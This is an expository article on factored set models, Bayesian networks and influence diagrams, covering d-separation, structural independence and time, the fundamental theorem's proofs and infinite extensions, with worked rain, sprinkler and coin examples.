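# Translating between Bayesian networks, factored set models and influence diagrams

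## Three ways to write down what depends on what

Bayesian networks, factored set models and influence diagrams are three notations for recording which quantities in a situation depend on which others. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each quantity, or variable, is a node with a table of probabilities, and arrows join the nodes. A factored set model starts from a finite set of possibilities laid out as a product, the way a grid is the product of its rows and its columns, and each variable is a function on that set. An influence diagram is also a graph, with nodes for chance, decisions and utilities. Often more than one of these notations can describe the same situation. Translating a model from one to another can be fairly mechanical, but whether the new model still gives correct answers depends on which questions one uses it for.

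*On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013; written in 1988) traces graphs of this kind back at least to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed them into Bayesian networks during the 1980s and later into a theory of causation. Influence diagrams are a little older than Bayesian networks. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates their invention to the mid-1970s, as a substitute for awkward decision trees. Garrabrant introduced factored sets in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research nonprofit. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restated the theory, with a new formalism and a neater proof by Matthias Mayer and a comparison with Bayesian networks by Magdalena Wache. Pearl's method takes the list of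 variables as given, so a doctor who misidentifies a symptom reasons from a wrong list. Garrabrant wanted to start instead from a bare set of outcomes with probabilities and admit every variable that could be defined on it. Many of those variables are exact functions of one another, and graphs handle such variables badly.

### Bayesian networks and d-separation

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them, such that nobody who follows the arrows ever returns to the starting point. The parents of a node are the nodes with an arrow into it, and its descendants are the nodes one can reach from it along arrows. A Bayesian network consists of such a graph and a joint distribution that splits into one term per node:

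$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{the values of the parents of node } i).$$

A standard example, from Garrabrant's talk slides in *Finite Factored Sets*, has five variables: the season, whether a sprinkler ran, whether it rained, whether the ground is wet, and whether it is slippery. Arrows run from the season to the sprinkler and to rain, from each of those to wet ground, and from wet ground to slipperiness. If every variable has two values, there are 32 joint outcomes, and an arbitrary distribution over them takes 31 numbers. The network needs only eleven: one for the season, two each for the sprinkler and rain, four for the ground, and two for slipperiness. It needs fewer because the graph imposes independences, which the d-separation test finds.

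Three consecutive nodes on a path can form a chain, a fork or a collider. Rain → wet ground → slippery is a chain. Rain makes slippery ground more likely, but once the ground is known to be wet, learning that it rained gives no further information about whether it is slippery. Sprinkler ← season → rain is a fork. The sprinkler and rain are dependent because both vary with the season, and they become independent once the season is known.

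Observing the middle variable has the opposite effect in a collider, such as sprinkler → wet ground ← rain, where it makes two independent causes dependent. Suppose that in the current season it rains with probability 0.3, the sprinkler runs with probability 0.1 independently of rain, and the ground is wet exactly when at least one of these happens. The ground is then wet with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. For someone who sees wet ground, the probability of rain is 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. If they then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain drops back to 0.3, because the sprinkler alone accounts for the wet ground. Observing a later consequence of the wet ground, such as a slippery path, also makes rain and the sprinkler dependent.

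The general definition combines these patterns. A path may follow arrows in either direction. A set of nodes Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in Z, or a collider that is outside Z and has no descendant in Z. Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. In the example, Z = {season} d-separates the sprinkler from rain. The path through the season is blocked because the season is a non-collider in Z. The path through wet ground is blocked because wet ground is a collider, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. Adding slipperiness to Z unblocks the second path, because slipperiness is a descendant of wet ground, so the sprinkler and rain are no longer d-separated.

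The d-separation test is sound, meaning that if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over the graph. It is also complete: if X and Y are independent given Z in every such distribution, then Z d-separates them. In *Causal Networks*, another paper from 1988, Verma and Pearl (2013) prove soundness by adding variables one at a time in an order that respects the arrows. Their proof uses only four rules about independence. One is symmetry, and another is that if X is independent of Y given Z, and of W given Y and Z, then X is independent of Y and W together given Z. Because the proof relies on these rules and not on probabilities, it also covers other relations that obey them, including some from database theory.

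Geiger and Pearl proved that the graph test is complete. For any independence statement that fails the test, they construct a distribution that fits the graph and violates the statement. No other way of reading the same graph could therefore find more independences, unless it used extra information, such as that one variable is an exact function of its parents. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) reaches the same test without probabilities. It lets the nodes take values by arbitrary functions on the graph and proves that d-separation coincides with a notion of separation about whether changing one node's value can alter another's.

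### When a graph fits a distribution exactly

The theorem is about the independences shared by every distribution that fits the graph, but a single distribution can have others because its particular probabilities happen to produce them. A distribution satisfies the Markov condition for a graph if every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the distribution. It satisfies faithfulness if every independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. If both hold, the graph is a perfect map of the distribution.

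Verma and Pearl give a simple method for building a graph that always satisfies the Markov condition. The modeller puts the variables in any order and, for each one, chooses as parents a set of earlier variables that makes it independent of all the other earlier ones. A different order may produce a different graph, so an arrow in the graph need not represent a cause.

Faithfulness is the harder half, and the graph X → Y is enough to see how it fails. Let p be the probability that X = 1, and let a and b be the probabilities that Y = 1 when X is 0 and when X is 1. Then

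$$P(X=1,Y=1)-P(X=1)\,P(Y=1)=p(1-p)(b-a).$$

X and Y are independent only when this expression is zero, so either X never varies or b equals a exactly. If p, a and b are drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the unit cube, this has probability zero. *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (Meek 2013, originally from 1995) proves the general version for discrete variables. Each independence that the graph does not imply is a polynomial equation in the table entries that some tables do not satisfy. The solutions of each equation have zero volume, and there are only finitely many equations, so all their solutions together also have zero volume. Every graph is therefore a perfect map of almost all the distributions on it, and in particular of at least one.

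How reassuring this theorem is depends on where the tables come from. Tables that describe natural processes may come from a smooth distribution, but a variable defined as the sum of two others has a table of exact zeros and ones, which is the kind the theorem treats as negligible. Meek also warns that in a finite sample, a near violation of faithfulness can look much like a real one. The theorem also starts from a graph, whereas someone who starts from a distribution may find that it has no perfect map, as Geiger and Pearl already noted.

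### Factored sets

A partition of a set divides it into non-empty parts that do not overlap. It amounts to a question that has one answer for each element. A factorization is a collection of these questions in which each question has more than one possible answer and every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. A factored set is a set together with a factorization of it, and the questions in the factorization are its factors.

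Three questions each split the set {00, 01, 10, 11} into two pairs: what the first bit is, what the second bit is, and whether the bits match. Any two of these questions make a factorization, because each combination of answers picks out exactly one element. For example, only 10 has first bit 1 and bits that differ. All three together do not make a factorization, since no element has first bit 0, second bit 0 and bits that differ. The set therefore has four factorizations, three from these pairs of questions and a trivial one whose only factor is the question of which element it is. The number of factorizations grows quickly for larger sets (Garrabrant counts 1,681 for a set of eight), except that a set of prime size has only the trivial one, because the numbers of answers must multiply to the size of the set.

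In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, Garrabrant described factors as independent sources of randomness, so they don't correspond to the nodes of a graph. If Y depends partly on X, one factor supplies the randomness in X, and another supplies only the randomness that remains in Y once X is known. A product distribution on a factored set makes all the factors independent, so the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its answers. If the factors are the first and second bit, two numbers fix a product distribution on the four elements. Under the trivial factorization, every distribution is a product distribution, and fixing one takes three numbers.

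A factored set model consists of a factored set and a function from it to what somebody observes. Garrabrant and colleagues call this a factored space model. It models a distribution over observations if the function turns some product distribution on the factored set into that distribution. The function may map different elements to the same observation, so the model can include hidden factors. If two people each toss a fair coin and report only whether at least one came up heads, the factored set has four elements, and the two possible observations have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4.

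### History, structural independence and structural time

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose answers fix its value. For the four-element set, the histories depend on the factorization:

| Factors | History of the first bit | History of the second bit | History of "do they match?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit, second bit | First bit | Second bit | Both factors |
| First bit, match | First bit | Both factors | Match |
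| Second bit, match | Both factors | Second bit | Match |
| Which element | The single factor | The single factor | The single factor |

"Smallest" here means contained in every other set of factors that fixes the variable. Garrabrant shows that if two sets of factors each fix a variable, so does their overlap, which guarantees a smallest set when there are finitely many factors. With infinitely many factors, a smallest set may not exist. For example, any tail of an infinite string of bits is enough to tell whether the string has finitely many ones, but no bit is in every tail.

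Two variables are structurally independent if their histories are disjoint. With the first and second bit as factors, the two bits are structurally independent, and neither is structurally independent of whether they match. Statistical independence is different because it can hold by coincidence. If both bits are fair coin tosses, the first bit is statistically independent of whether they match, but only because the second coin happens to be exactly fair. If the second coin instead lands on 1 with probability 0.51, the bits match with probability 0.51 when the first bit is 1 and 0.49 when it is 0. (Garrabrant and colleagues use this example but mistakenly put the bias on the first coin. With the second coin still fair, the first bit would stay independent of whether the bits match.) The two coins are independent of each other whatever their biases.

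One variable is before another in structural time if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the containment is proper. In the second row of the table, the first bit is strictly before the second, while in the first row neither is before the other. The name "time" fits in a limited sense that doesn't involve a clock. If the answers to the factors become known one at a time, in any order, a variable that is before another is never settled after it.

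History needs a more careful definition when we condition. Suppose two people toss coins, with one factor for each coin, and we learn that the results match, so the possible outcomes are {00, 11}. If a history only had to fix the variable, either factor alone would do for the first coin, since the coins agree. But the overlap of these two sets is empty, and the empty set fixes nothing, so there would be no smallest set to serve as the history. Picking one of the two sets by hand would not help. If each coin had its own factor as its history, the coins would pass the test for independence given that they match, even though each determines the other.

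The definition therefore adds a product condition. A set of factors can be a history given an event only if the event is a product of two parts, one that restricts the factors in the set and one that restricts the rest. The event {00, 11} is not such a product for the first factor alone, because each coin can still be 0 or 1 and a product would also have to contain 01 and 10. Only the empty set and the set of both factors meet the condition, and the empty set does not determine either coin. Given that the coins match, each coin's history is therefore both factors, so the coins are no longer structurally independent. The event that the first coin shows 0, by contrast, is the product of {0} and {0, 1}. Given this event, the second coin's history is still its own factor, and the first coin's is empty because the coin is constant.

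Two variables are structurally independent given a third only if their histories are disjoint given each value of the third. Structural independence is the counterpart of d-separation and has its own soundness and completeness theorem. It applies to any function on the set, whether or not that function appears as a node in a graph.

### Four things a translation may keep

A translation turns a model in one notation into a model in another. At minimum, the new model should fit the same probability distributions over the observed variables as the old one.

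A factored set model can fit a distribution without representing its independences. For example, two independent fair coins have a trivial factored set model with one factor and four possible outcomes. This model fits their distribution exactly, but the one factor is in the history of both coins, so they fail the test for structural independence.

The third thing is the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals, which a translation can lose even when it preserves the distributions and independences. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y equal X nine times out of ten. The graphs X → Y and Y → X are both perfect maps of this distribution. A Bayesian network is causal when its arrows also determine what happens if someone sets a variable. The chosen value replaces that node's table, and the other tables stay the same. Setting X to 1 therefore makes the probability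 that Y = 1 equal to 0.9 if the arrow runs from X to Y, but leaves it at 0.5 if the arrow runs from Y to X. A translation that reversed the arrow would pass every test on observed data but give a wrong answer about this intervention.

Counterfactuals require more information than interventions do. Suppose the arrow does run from X to Y, and on some occasion both were 1. Would Y still have been 1 if X had been 0? The network's tables do not determine the answer, but *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) works out how far tables of this kind restrict it. The probability that Y would be 1 under both settings of X cannot exceed 0.1, the probability that Y = 1 when X is 0. Dividing by 0.9, the probability that Y = 1 when X is 1, shows that the probability that Y would still have been 1 is at most 1/9. It could also be zero, and causal models that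 agree on every observation and every intervention can give either extreme. A translation can therefore preserve interventions but leave counterfactuals undetermined, or determine them by adding an assumption that the original model did not contain.

The last item is the ranking of policies, which matters once a model contains decisions. A policy is a rule that gives the choice, or the probabilities of choices, for each thing the agent may observe, and the ranking orders policies by expected utility. Suppose an agent can set X, gains 1 if Y turns out to be 1, and loses 0.2 for setting X to 1. With the arrow from X to Y, setting X to 1 has expected utility 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and setting it to 0 has 0.1. With the arrow from Y to X, the values are 0.3 and 0.5, so the ranking reverses. The ranking can also stay the same when a translation gets other things wrong. If a translation of the X → Y model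 changed the 0.9 to 0.8, the distribution and the answer about the intervention would be wrong, but the two choices would have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and the agent would still do best to set X to 1.

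## Rain, wet grass and a slippery path: turning a Bayesian network into a factored set model

Every finite Bayesian network has a corresponding factored set model. Garrabrant and colleagues construct it by turning each row of each probability table into a separate factor. A chain of three variables, rain → wet → slippery, shows how this works.

Suppose it rains with probability 0.3. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't, perhaps because of dew. The path is slippery with probability 0.7 if the grass is wet and 0.1 if the grass is dry. The network's probability tables hold these five numbers, and each becomes the probability of a "yes" for one binary factor.

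| Factor | Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| R | Does it rain? | 0.3 |
| W₁ | Will the grass be wet if it rains? | 0.9 |
| W₀ | Will the grass be wet if it doesn't rain? | 0.2 |
| S₁ | Will the path be slippery if the grass is wet? | 0.7 |
| S₀ | Will the path be slippery if the grass is dry? | 0.1 |

Each point of the factored set is a list of five binary answers, so the set has 2⁵ = 32 points. A product distribution on these points has five free parameters, the same number as in the network's tables.

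We get from a point to an observation by following the arrows. The answer to R determines whether it rains. If it rains, the answer to W₁ determines whether the grass is wet; otherwise the answer to W₀ does. Likewise, if the grass is wet, the answer to S₁ determines whether the path is slippery; otherwise the answer to S₀ does. Two of the five answers are always unused, so each of the eight possible observations comes from four points.

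In the network, the probability of rain, wet grass and a slippery path together is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.189. In the factored set model, four points produce this observation. They all have "yes" for R, W₁ and S₁, and differ only in W₀ and S₀. Their probabilities are 0.00378, 0.03402, 0.01512 and 0.13608, which also add up to 0.189. The totals have to agree because W₀ and S₀ are unused when it rains, and the four points cover every combination of their values, whose probabilities add up to 1.

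In general, a node v gets one factor for each setting of its parents, and the possible answers to that factor are the possible values of v. If ω is a point of the factored set and pa(v) stands for the parents of v, the value of v at ω is

$$X_v(\omega)=\omega_{(v,\,s)},\qquad\text{where } s=X_{\mathrm{pa}(v)}(\omega).$$

The formula computes the child's value from its parents' values. This isn't circular, because the graph has no cycles. A node without parents has a single factor.

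The construction makes W₀ and W₁ independent, an assumption that is not in the graph. We can't test it by observation because we never see both values on the same day, but it matters for counterfactuals.

### Histories in the chain

The history of rain is {R}, the history of wet grass is {R, W₀, W₁}, and the history of the slippery path is all five factors. The histories of rain and the slippery path share R, so the two variables are not structurally independent. They are not statistically independent either, because the path is slippery with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 if it rains and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 if it doesn't.

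In the graph, conditioning on wet grass blocks the only path between rain and slipperiness. To find the same result in the factored set, we need the histories given that the grass is wet. The event that the grass is wet contains 16 of the 32 points. Either it rains and W₁ is "yes", with W₀ free, or it doesn't rain and W₀ is "yes", with W₁ free. S₀ and S₁ are free in both cases, so the event is a product of two parts, one that restricts R, W₀ and W₁ and another that allows every combination of S₀ and S₁.

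The part with R, W₀ and W₁ does not split further. If R could be separated from the other two, the event would contain every combination of a possible answer to R with a possible pair of answers to W₀ and W₁. "No rain" is possible when the grass is wet, and so is "W₀ no, W₁ yes", but together they make the grass dry. The same combination rules out separating W₀. W₁ can't be separated either, because "W₁ no" and "rain" are each possible when the grass is wet but together make it dry.

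The history of rain given wet grass is therefore {R, W₀, W₁}. Given wet grass, the slipperiness of the path is the answer to S₁, so its history is {S₁}. Given dry grass, the history of rain is again {R, W₀, W₁}, and the history of slipperiness is {S₀}. The histories are disjoint in both cases, so rain and slipperiness are structurally independent given the state of the grass.

W₀ has no influence on the weather, but it belongs to the history of rain here because it affects the probability of rain given wet grass. With the numbers above, the grass is wet with probability 0.41, and the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. If dew were more common and W₀ had probability 0.4, this conditional probability would fall to 0.27/0.55, or about 0.49.

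### What carries over for every finite network

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three properties of the construction for all finite networks. The most basic is that a distribution factorizes over the graph exactly when the constructed factored set model is a model of it. Any given combination of node values occurs at exactly those points where, for each node, one particular factor has one particular answer. These factors are distinct and independent, so the combination's probability is a product with one term per node, which is the network's formula. Conversely, if a distribution factorizes over the graph, copying its tables into the factors gives the required model.

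Two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when they are structurally independent given it. This follows from two soundness and completeness theorems. D-separation identifies the independences shared by all distributions on the graph, and structural independence identifies those shared by all product distributions on the factored set. Both families give the same distributions over the nodes, so the two tests agree about the nodes. If the graph is a perfect map of some distribution, then the factored set model is too, when restricted to the nodes.

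The third property is that one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it in structural time. The history of a node consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. In the chain, the history of rain is contained in that of wet grass, which is contained in that of the slippery path. This order depends only on the graph. Rain would still be before wet grass if W₀ and W₁ both had probability 0.5, even though wet grass would then be statistically independent of rain.

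Equivalently, X is before Y in structural time exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. These variables must include the factors as well as the nodes. No two nodes of the chain are structurally independent, so a test that used only nodes would put rain before wet grass and wet grass before rain. W₁ is structurally independent of rain but not of wet grass, so wet grass is not before rain.

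Mayer (2024) points out in *A Theory of Structural Independence* that d-separation and ancestry together determine the whole graph. (His sentence matching ancestors to histories swaps the two nodes.) Two nodes have an arrow between them exactly when no set of other nodes d-separates them, and ancestry gives the arrow's direction. A reader could therefore reconstruct the network from the factored set and the node variables alone.

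However, the construction takes the directions of the arrows from the graph without testing them. The reversed chain slippery → wet → rain has the same d-separations and fits the same distributions. With the numbers above, its tables would give a probability of 0.346 that the path is slippery. The grass would be wet with probability 0.83 if the path is slippery and 0.19 if it isn't, and it would have rained with probability 0.66 if the grass is wet and 0.05 if it is dry. The construction turns these tables into another factored set with 32 points. Both models give the same joint distribution over the three variables, but the second reverses their order in structural time, so the slippery path comes before the wet grass and the rain.

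### A map that is not quite one-to-one

The proofs of the first two properties rely on a lemma that the map from product distributions on the factored set to distributions on the graph is one-to-one and onto. However, the map is not always one-to-one. If it never rains, W₁ is never used, so a product distribution that gives it probability 0.9 leads to the same observations as one that gives it 0.5. The formula for the inverse map uses the probability of wet grass given rain, which is undefined when rain has probability zero, and the lemma's proof conditions on the same event.

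The later results still hold because they need only two weaker facts. First, every product distribution maps to a distribution on the graph, which follows from the product argument above without any conditioning. Second, every distribution on the graph comes from at least one product distribution, because an unused factor can have any probabilities. The map is also one-to-one if we consider only distributions in which every setting of the parents has positive probability.

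The matching count of five parameters is therefore a count of table entries. Copying tables into factors and back loses no information, even for a place where it never rains. Going from the tables to the distribution of observations does lose information, in both the network and the factored set. The lost row doesn't matter to someone who only watches the grass, but someone who wants to predict the effect of artificial rain needs it.

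### Soundness and completeness

The theorem behind the second property concerns any three variables X, Y and Z on a finite factored set, whether or not they come from a graph. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every product distribution. Garrabrant proved this in 2021 and called it the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. To avoid dividing by zero, both papers define independence of events A and B given C by the equation

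$$P(C\cap A)\,P(C\cap B)=P(C)\,P(C\cap A\cap B),$$

which holds trivially if C has probability zero.

A short calculation proves soundness. If A and B have disjoint histories given C, then C is a product of two parts, with A restricting only one part and B only the other. Each of the four probabilities in the equation is then a product of two numbers, and the same four numbers appear on both sides. For rain and a slippery path given wet grass, the left side is 0.27 × 0.287 and the right side is 0.41 × 0.189, both of which equal 0.07749.

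Completeness is harder, because one has to get from a fact about probabilities to a fact about sets. Garrabrant's proof represents events by polynomials. Each answer to each factor gets its own symbol, a point becomes the product of the symbols for its answers, and an event becomes the sum of its points. Let r stand for "yes" to R and r̄ for "no", and likewise for the other factors. The event that the grass is wet becomes

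$$Q_{\text{wet}}=\bigl(r\,w_1(w_0+\bar w_0)+\bar r\,w_0(w_1+\bar w_1)\bigr)\,(s_1+\bar s_1)\,(s_0+\bar s_0).$$

Replacing the symbols by their probabilities gives the probability of the event, here 0.41.

If A and B are independent given C in every product distribution, then the polynomials for the four events satisfy the independence equation whenever the symbols stand for probabilities. Garrabrant shows by rescaling that they also satisfy it for all positive values of the symbols, so the equation is an identity between polynomials. The polynomial for C therefore divides the product of the polynomials for A ∩ C and B ∩ C.

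Polynomials factor uniquely into irreducible polynomials, as integers do into primes. The irreducible parts of the polynomial for C correspond to the blocks of factors that C ties together. In the polynomial for wet grass, the long bracket corresponds to the block {R, W₀, W₁}, and the two short brackets correspond to S₁ and S₀. If X and Y are independent given C, each irreducible part divides the product of the polynomials for "X = x and C" and "Y = y and C" for all values x and y, so it must divide at least one of the two. It must also divide the first polynomial for every x or the second for every y, because otherwise some x and y would give two polynomials that it doesn't divide. In the first case, the block has no influence on X given C and lies outside X's history. In the second, the same is true of Y, so no block can belong to both histories.

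In the chain, the polynomial for "rain and wet grass" lacks the long bracket but contains s₁ + s̄₁. The polynomial for "slippery path and wet grass" contains the long bracket but lacks s₁ + s̄₁. Their product contains every factor of the polynomial for wet grass, as the theorem requires. If we don't condition on the grass, the polynomial for the whole set contains r + r̄, which divides neither the polynomial for rain nor the one for a slippery path. Some product distribution must therefore make rain and a slippery path dependent.

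The newer proof by Garrabrant and colleagues uses irrelevant factors instead of this factorization. A factor is irrelevant to A given C if changing the probabilities of that factor alone never changes P(A | C). For example, the probability of a slippery path given wet grass is the probability of S₁, so the other four factors are irrelevant to it. The probability of rain given wet grass depends only on R, W₀ and W₁. In both cases, the relevant factors are exactly those in the history.

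Suppose again that A and B are independent given C in every product distribution, and take two product distributions P and Q that give C positive probability and differ in only one factor. Their average is then also a product distribution, which would generally be false if they differed in two factors. Writing out the independence equation for P, for Q and for their average, and cancelling the common terms, leaves

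$$\bigl(P(A\mid C)-Q(A\mid C)\bigr)\bigl(P(B\mid C)-Q(B\mid C)\bigr)=0.$$

Moving from P to Q can therefore change the conditional probability of A or that of B, but not both.

Every factor is irrelevant to A for all pairs of distributions or irrelevant to B for all pairs. To prove this, suppose that a factor affects A for some pair. By continuity, it also affects A for all nearby pairs, so it doesn't affect B for any of them. Clearing the denominators turns the change in the probability of B into a polynomial, and a polynomial that is zero on a whole neighbourhood is zero everywhere. The factor is therefore irrelevant to B for all pairs.

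The remaining step, and the hardest, is to show that the relevant factors always make up the history. A factor outside the history cancels out of P(A | C), so it is irrelevant. For the converse, the relevant factors must satisfy both conditions in the definition of history. Garrabrant and colleagues first show that, given C, the relevant factors are independent of the irrelevant ones in every product distribution. They apply this to a distribution in which every point has positive probability. Conditional on C, only the points of C have positive probability. Since the conditional distribution splits into two independent parts, C must be a product of two sets, one over the relevant factors and one over the irrelevant ones, which is the product condition. The other condition is that the relevant factors determine whether A happens within C. If two points of C agree on the relevant factors,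 each can be treated as a product distribution with all its probability on that point. These distributions differ only in irrelevant factors, so A has the same probability under both and therefore happens at both points or at neither.

A stronger form of completeness assumes only that X and Y are independent given Z throughout some non-empty open set of product distributions. A set is open here if, for each of its members, it also contains all product distributions close enough to that member. To prove this form, we move every factor at a steady rate from a distribution in the open set to any other product distribution. The difference between the two sides of the independence equation is a polynomial in the distance travelled. This polynomial is zero at infinitely many distances near the start, so it is zero along the whole path.

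The chain shows why independence at a single distribution is not enough. If r, w₁, w₀, s₁ and s₀ now stand for the five probabilities of "yes", then

$$P(\text{rain, slippery})-P(\text{rain})\,P(\text{slippery})=r(1-r)(w_1-w_0)(s_1-s_0).$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.0882. It is zero if, for instance, the grass is equally likely to be wet in any weather, but there is no open set on which it is always zero.

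Therefore, if the factor probabilities are drawn from a smooth distribution, then with probability one the only independences are the structural ones, as in Meek's theorem about graphs. Here the result also covers variables that are exact functions of one another, because those functions are part of the factored set and don't depend on a special choice of probabilities.

### The number of factors

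The drawback of the construction is its size. A binary node with ten binary parents needs one factor for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of its parents. If the parents have no parents of their own, the model has 1,034 binary factors in all and therefore 2¹⁰³⁴ points, a number with 312 digits, while the eleven variables have only 2,048 joint outcomes.

An unrestricted table for the node also has 1,024 rows, so the factored set model has no more parameters than the network. The history of a node can be read from the graph without listing the points. The size of the set is an obstacle, however, to finding the history of an arbitrary function of the points or checking by enumeration whether an event splits into a product.

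Knowledge of the mechanism can reduce the number of factors. Suppose each of the ten parents is a possible source of water, and each source, when present, wets the grass with its own fixed probability, independently of the others. The grass then needs only one factor per source, and the model has 20 factors instead of 1,034, but it fits only distributions that such a mechanism can produce. Another option is to keep the table unrestricted but give each node a single factor that records its response to every setting of its parents. For ten binary parents, that factor has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible answers.

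### Infinitely many factors

A continuous parent takes the construction outside the finite theory. If slipperiness depends on the exact temperature, the path needs one factor for each possible temperature, but a finite factored set can have only finitely many factors, with finitely many answers each. The proofs also depend on this restriction. The 2021 proof uses polynomials with finitely many terms, and the 2024 proof turns one distribution into another by changing one factor at a time.

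Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem still holds without the restriction, when there are finitely many factors but some have infinitely many answers. Every variable still has a history in this case. When Z has at most countably many values, the conjecture follows from the finite theorem. Soundness follows from the same calculation as before. To prove completeness, one chooses finitely many answers for each factor and considers only product distributions concentrated on them. The finite theorem then shows that the histories are disjoint on this finite part of the set. Including more answers can only enlarge the histories, and they must eventually stop growing because there are finitely many factors. At that point they equal the histories on the whole set, so those are disjoint too.

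The argument fails when Z is continuous. Each exact temperature then has probability zero, so the independence equation is trivially true for each one. Independence therefore needs a definition that handles almost all values of Z at once.

Garrabrant did not expect the theorem to hold in its original form for infinitely many factors, and he gave an example. Let the points be all subsets of the natural numbers, with one factor for each number n, given by whether the subset contains n. Let X be whether the subset is empty, and let Y be whether it contains every number. The factor for n determines X when the subset contains no other number, and it determines Y when the subset contains every other number. Both histories must therefore include every factor, so X and Y should not count as structurally independent.

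But X and Y are independent in every product distribution. Let pₙ be the probability that the subset contains n. The probability that the subset contains every number is p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …, which can be positive only if pₙ approaches 1. In that case, the probability that the subset is empty, (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, is zero. So at least one of the two events has probability zero, and an event of probability zero is independent of every event. Completeness in its original form is therefore false for infinitely many factors.

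Some variables have no smallest set of factors that determines them, and so no history. An example is whether an infinite string of bits has finitely many ones. Garrabrant listed three ways to proceed. One could call two variables independent if some disjoint sets of factors determine them, without requiring those sets to be the smallest. One could define the history as the intersection of all sets of factors that determine the variable, even if the intersection doesn't determine it. Or one could merge the factors into finitely many groups and apply the usual definition to the groups. He preferred merging because he conjectured that only this approach would preserve the usual rules for combining independence statements. Taking intersections gives "finitely many ones" an empty history and so makes it independent of itself. Garrabrant thought this might be an advantage, since Kolmogorov's zero–one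 law implies that the answer has probability 0 or 1 in every product distribution.

The post *Countably Factored Spaces* addresses the problem for compact metric spaces, which can have countably many factors. History, independence and time remain well-defined there, but the post leaves one direction of the fundamental theorem unproved. Countably many factors would permit something like continuous time, which was one of Garrabrant's reasons for wanting an infinite theory. For example, there could be one factor for each rational number between 0 and 1. Each rational q could then have a variable that records the values of all factors up to q. Any two of these variables would have another between them in structural time.

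Mayer proves a version of the theorem for any number of factors, finite or infinite, and for continuous variables. He fixes a reference distribution in which all factors are independent and ignores events that have probability zero under that distribution. The history of X given Z becomes a random set of factors, which can vary with the value of Z. The theorem covers all distributions in which the factors are independent and every event with reference probability zero still has probability zero. X and Y are independent given Z in all of these distributions if and only if their random histories are disjoint with probability one.

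Mayer also has to change the product condition. In the finite theory, one can check it by looking at the shape of each event Z = z. He gives a counterexample showing that the shape is not enough in the infinite case, so his condition refers to conditional independence between the factors inside and outside the history.

With a reference distribution, the example about subsets no longer contradicts the theorem. If each number is included with probability 1/2 under the reference distribution, the empty set and the full set both have probability zero, so X and Y are constant with probability 1 and both have empty histories. If 0 is included with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on, the empty set has probability about 0.29. X's history then contains every factor, while Y's history is still empty.

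So the history of a variable now depends on the reference distribution, whereas in the finite theory it depends only on the factored set. No single reference distribution avoids this by covering all product distributions. For example, infinitely many fair coins almost surely land heads 50 percent of the time in the long run, while coins with a 0.51 probability of heads almost surely land heads 51 percent of the time, so each distribution gives probability zero to an event that has probability one under the other.

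Mayer's theorem also doesn't cover the construction with one factor per parent setting when the parent is continuous. The theorem applies only to variables that are measurable with respect to the factors, and a measurable event can depend on only countably many of them. Whether the path is slippery depends on the factor for whichever temperature occurs, and therefore on uncountably many factors. This problem doesn't arise for a parent with countably many values, such as the number of rainy days so far. For a continuous parent, the path needs a single factor instead, such as a random number between 0 and 1. The path is then slippery when this number is below the probability of slipperiness at the current temperature.

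## Two coins, their sum and a noisy reading: independences that no graph over the same variables shows

Two fair coins each land on 0 or 1. Let X be the pair of results and A their sum. Let Z be a noisy reading of the sum, equal to A with probability 0.9 and A + 1 with probability 0.1. This is a small version of an example by Garrabrant and colleagues, in which A is the mean of several quantities. They are interested in variables such as the temperature of a gas, which is an exact function of the energies of its particles.

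| X | A | P(Z = 0) | P(Z = 1) | P(Z = 2) | P(Z = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The rows for 01 and 10 give the same probabilities for Z, so once we know that the sum is 1, knowing which coin landed on 1 doesn't help us predict the reading. X and Z are therefore independent given A. A and Z are also independent given X, because A is constant once the pair is known. But Z depends on the pair. A reading of 2 has probability 0.9 if both coins land on 1, zero if both land on 0, and 0.275 overall.

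### Why no graph on the three nodes works

None of the 25 directed acyclic graphs on X, A and Z is a perfect map. Two nodes joined by an arrow are never d-separated, because the arrow itself is a path with no middle node that could block it. A perfect map must d-separate X from Z given A, and A from Z given X, so it can have no arrow between Z and either of the other nodes. But the graph then implies that Z is independent of the coins, which is false.

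Two graphs each show only one of the two independences. The chain X → A → Z shows that X and Z are independent given A, and the fork A ← X → Z shows that A and Z are independent given X. Both satisfy the Markov condition, and Verma and Pearl's method of building a graph from an ordering of the variables can produce either. In the order X, A, Z, the modeller may choose either A or X as the only parent of Z. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) note in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* that this choice disappears when every combination of values has positive probability, because each variable then has only one minimal set of parents for a given order.

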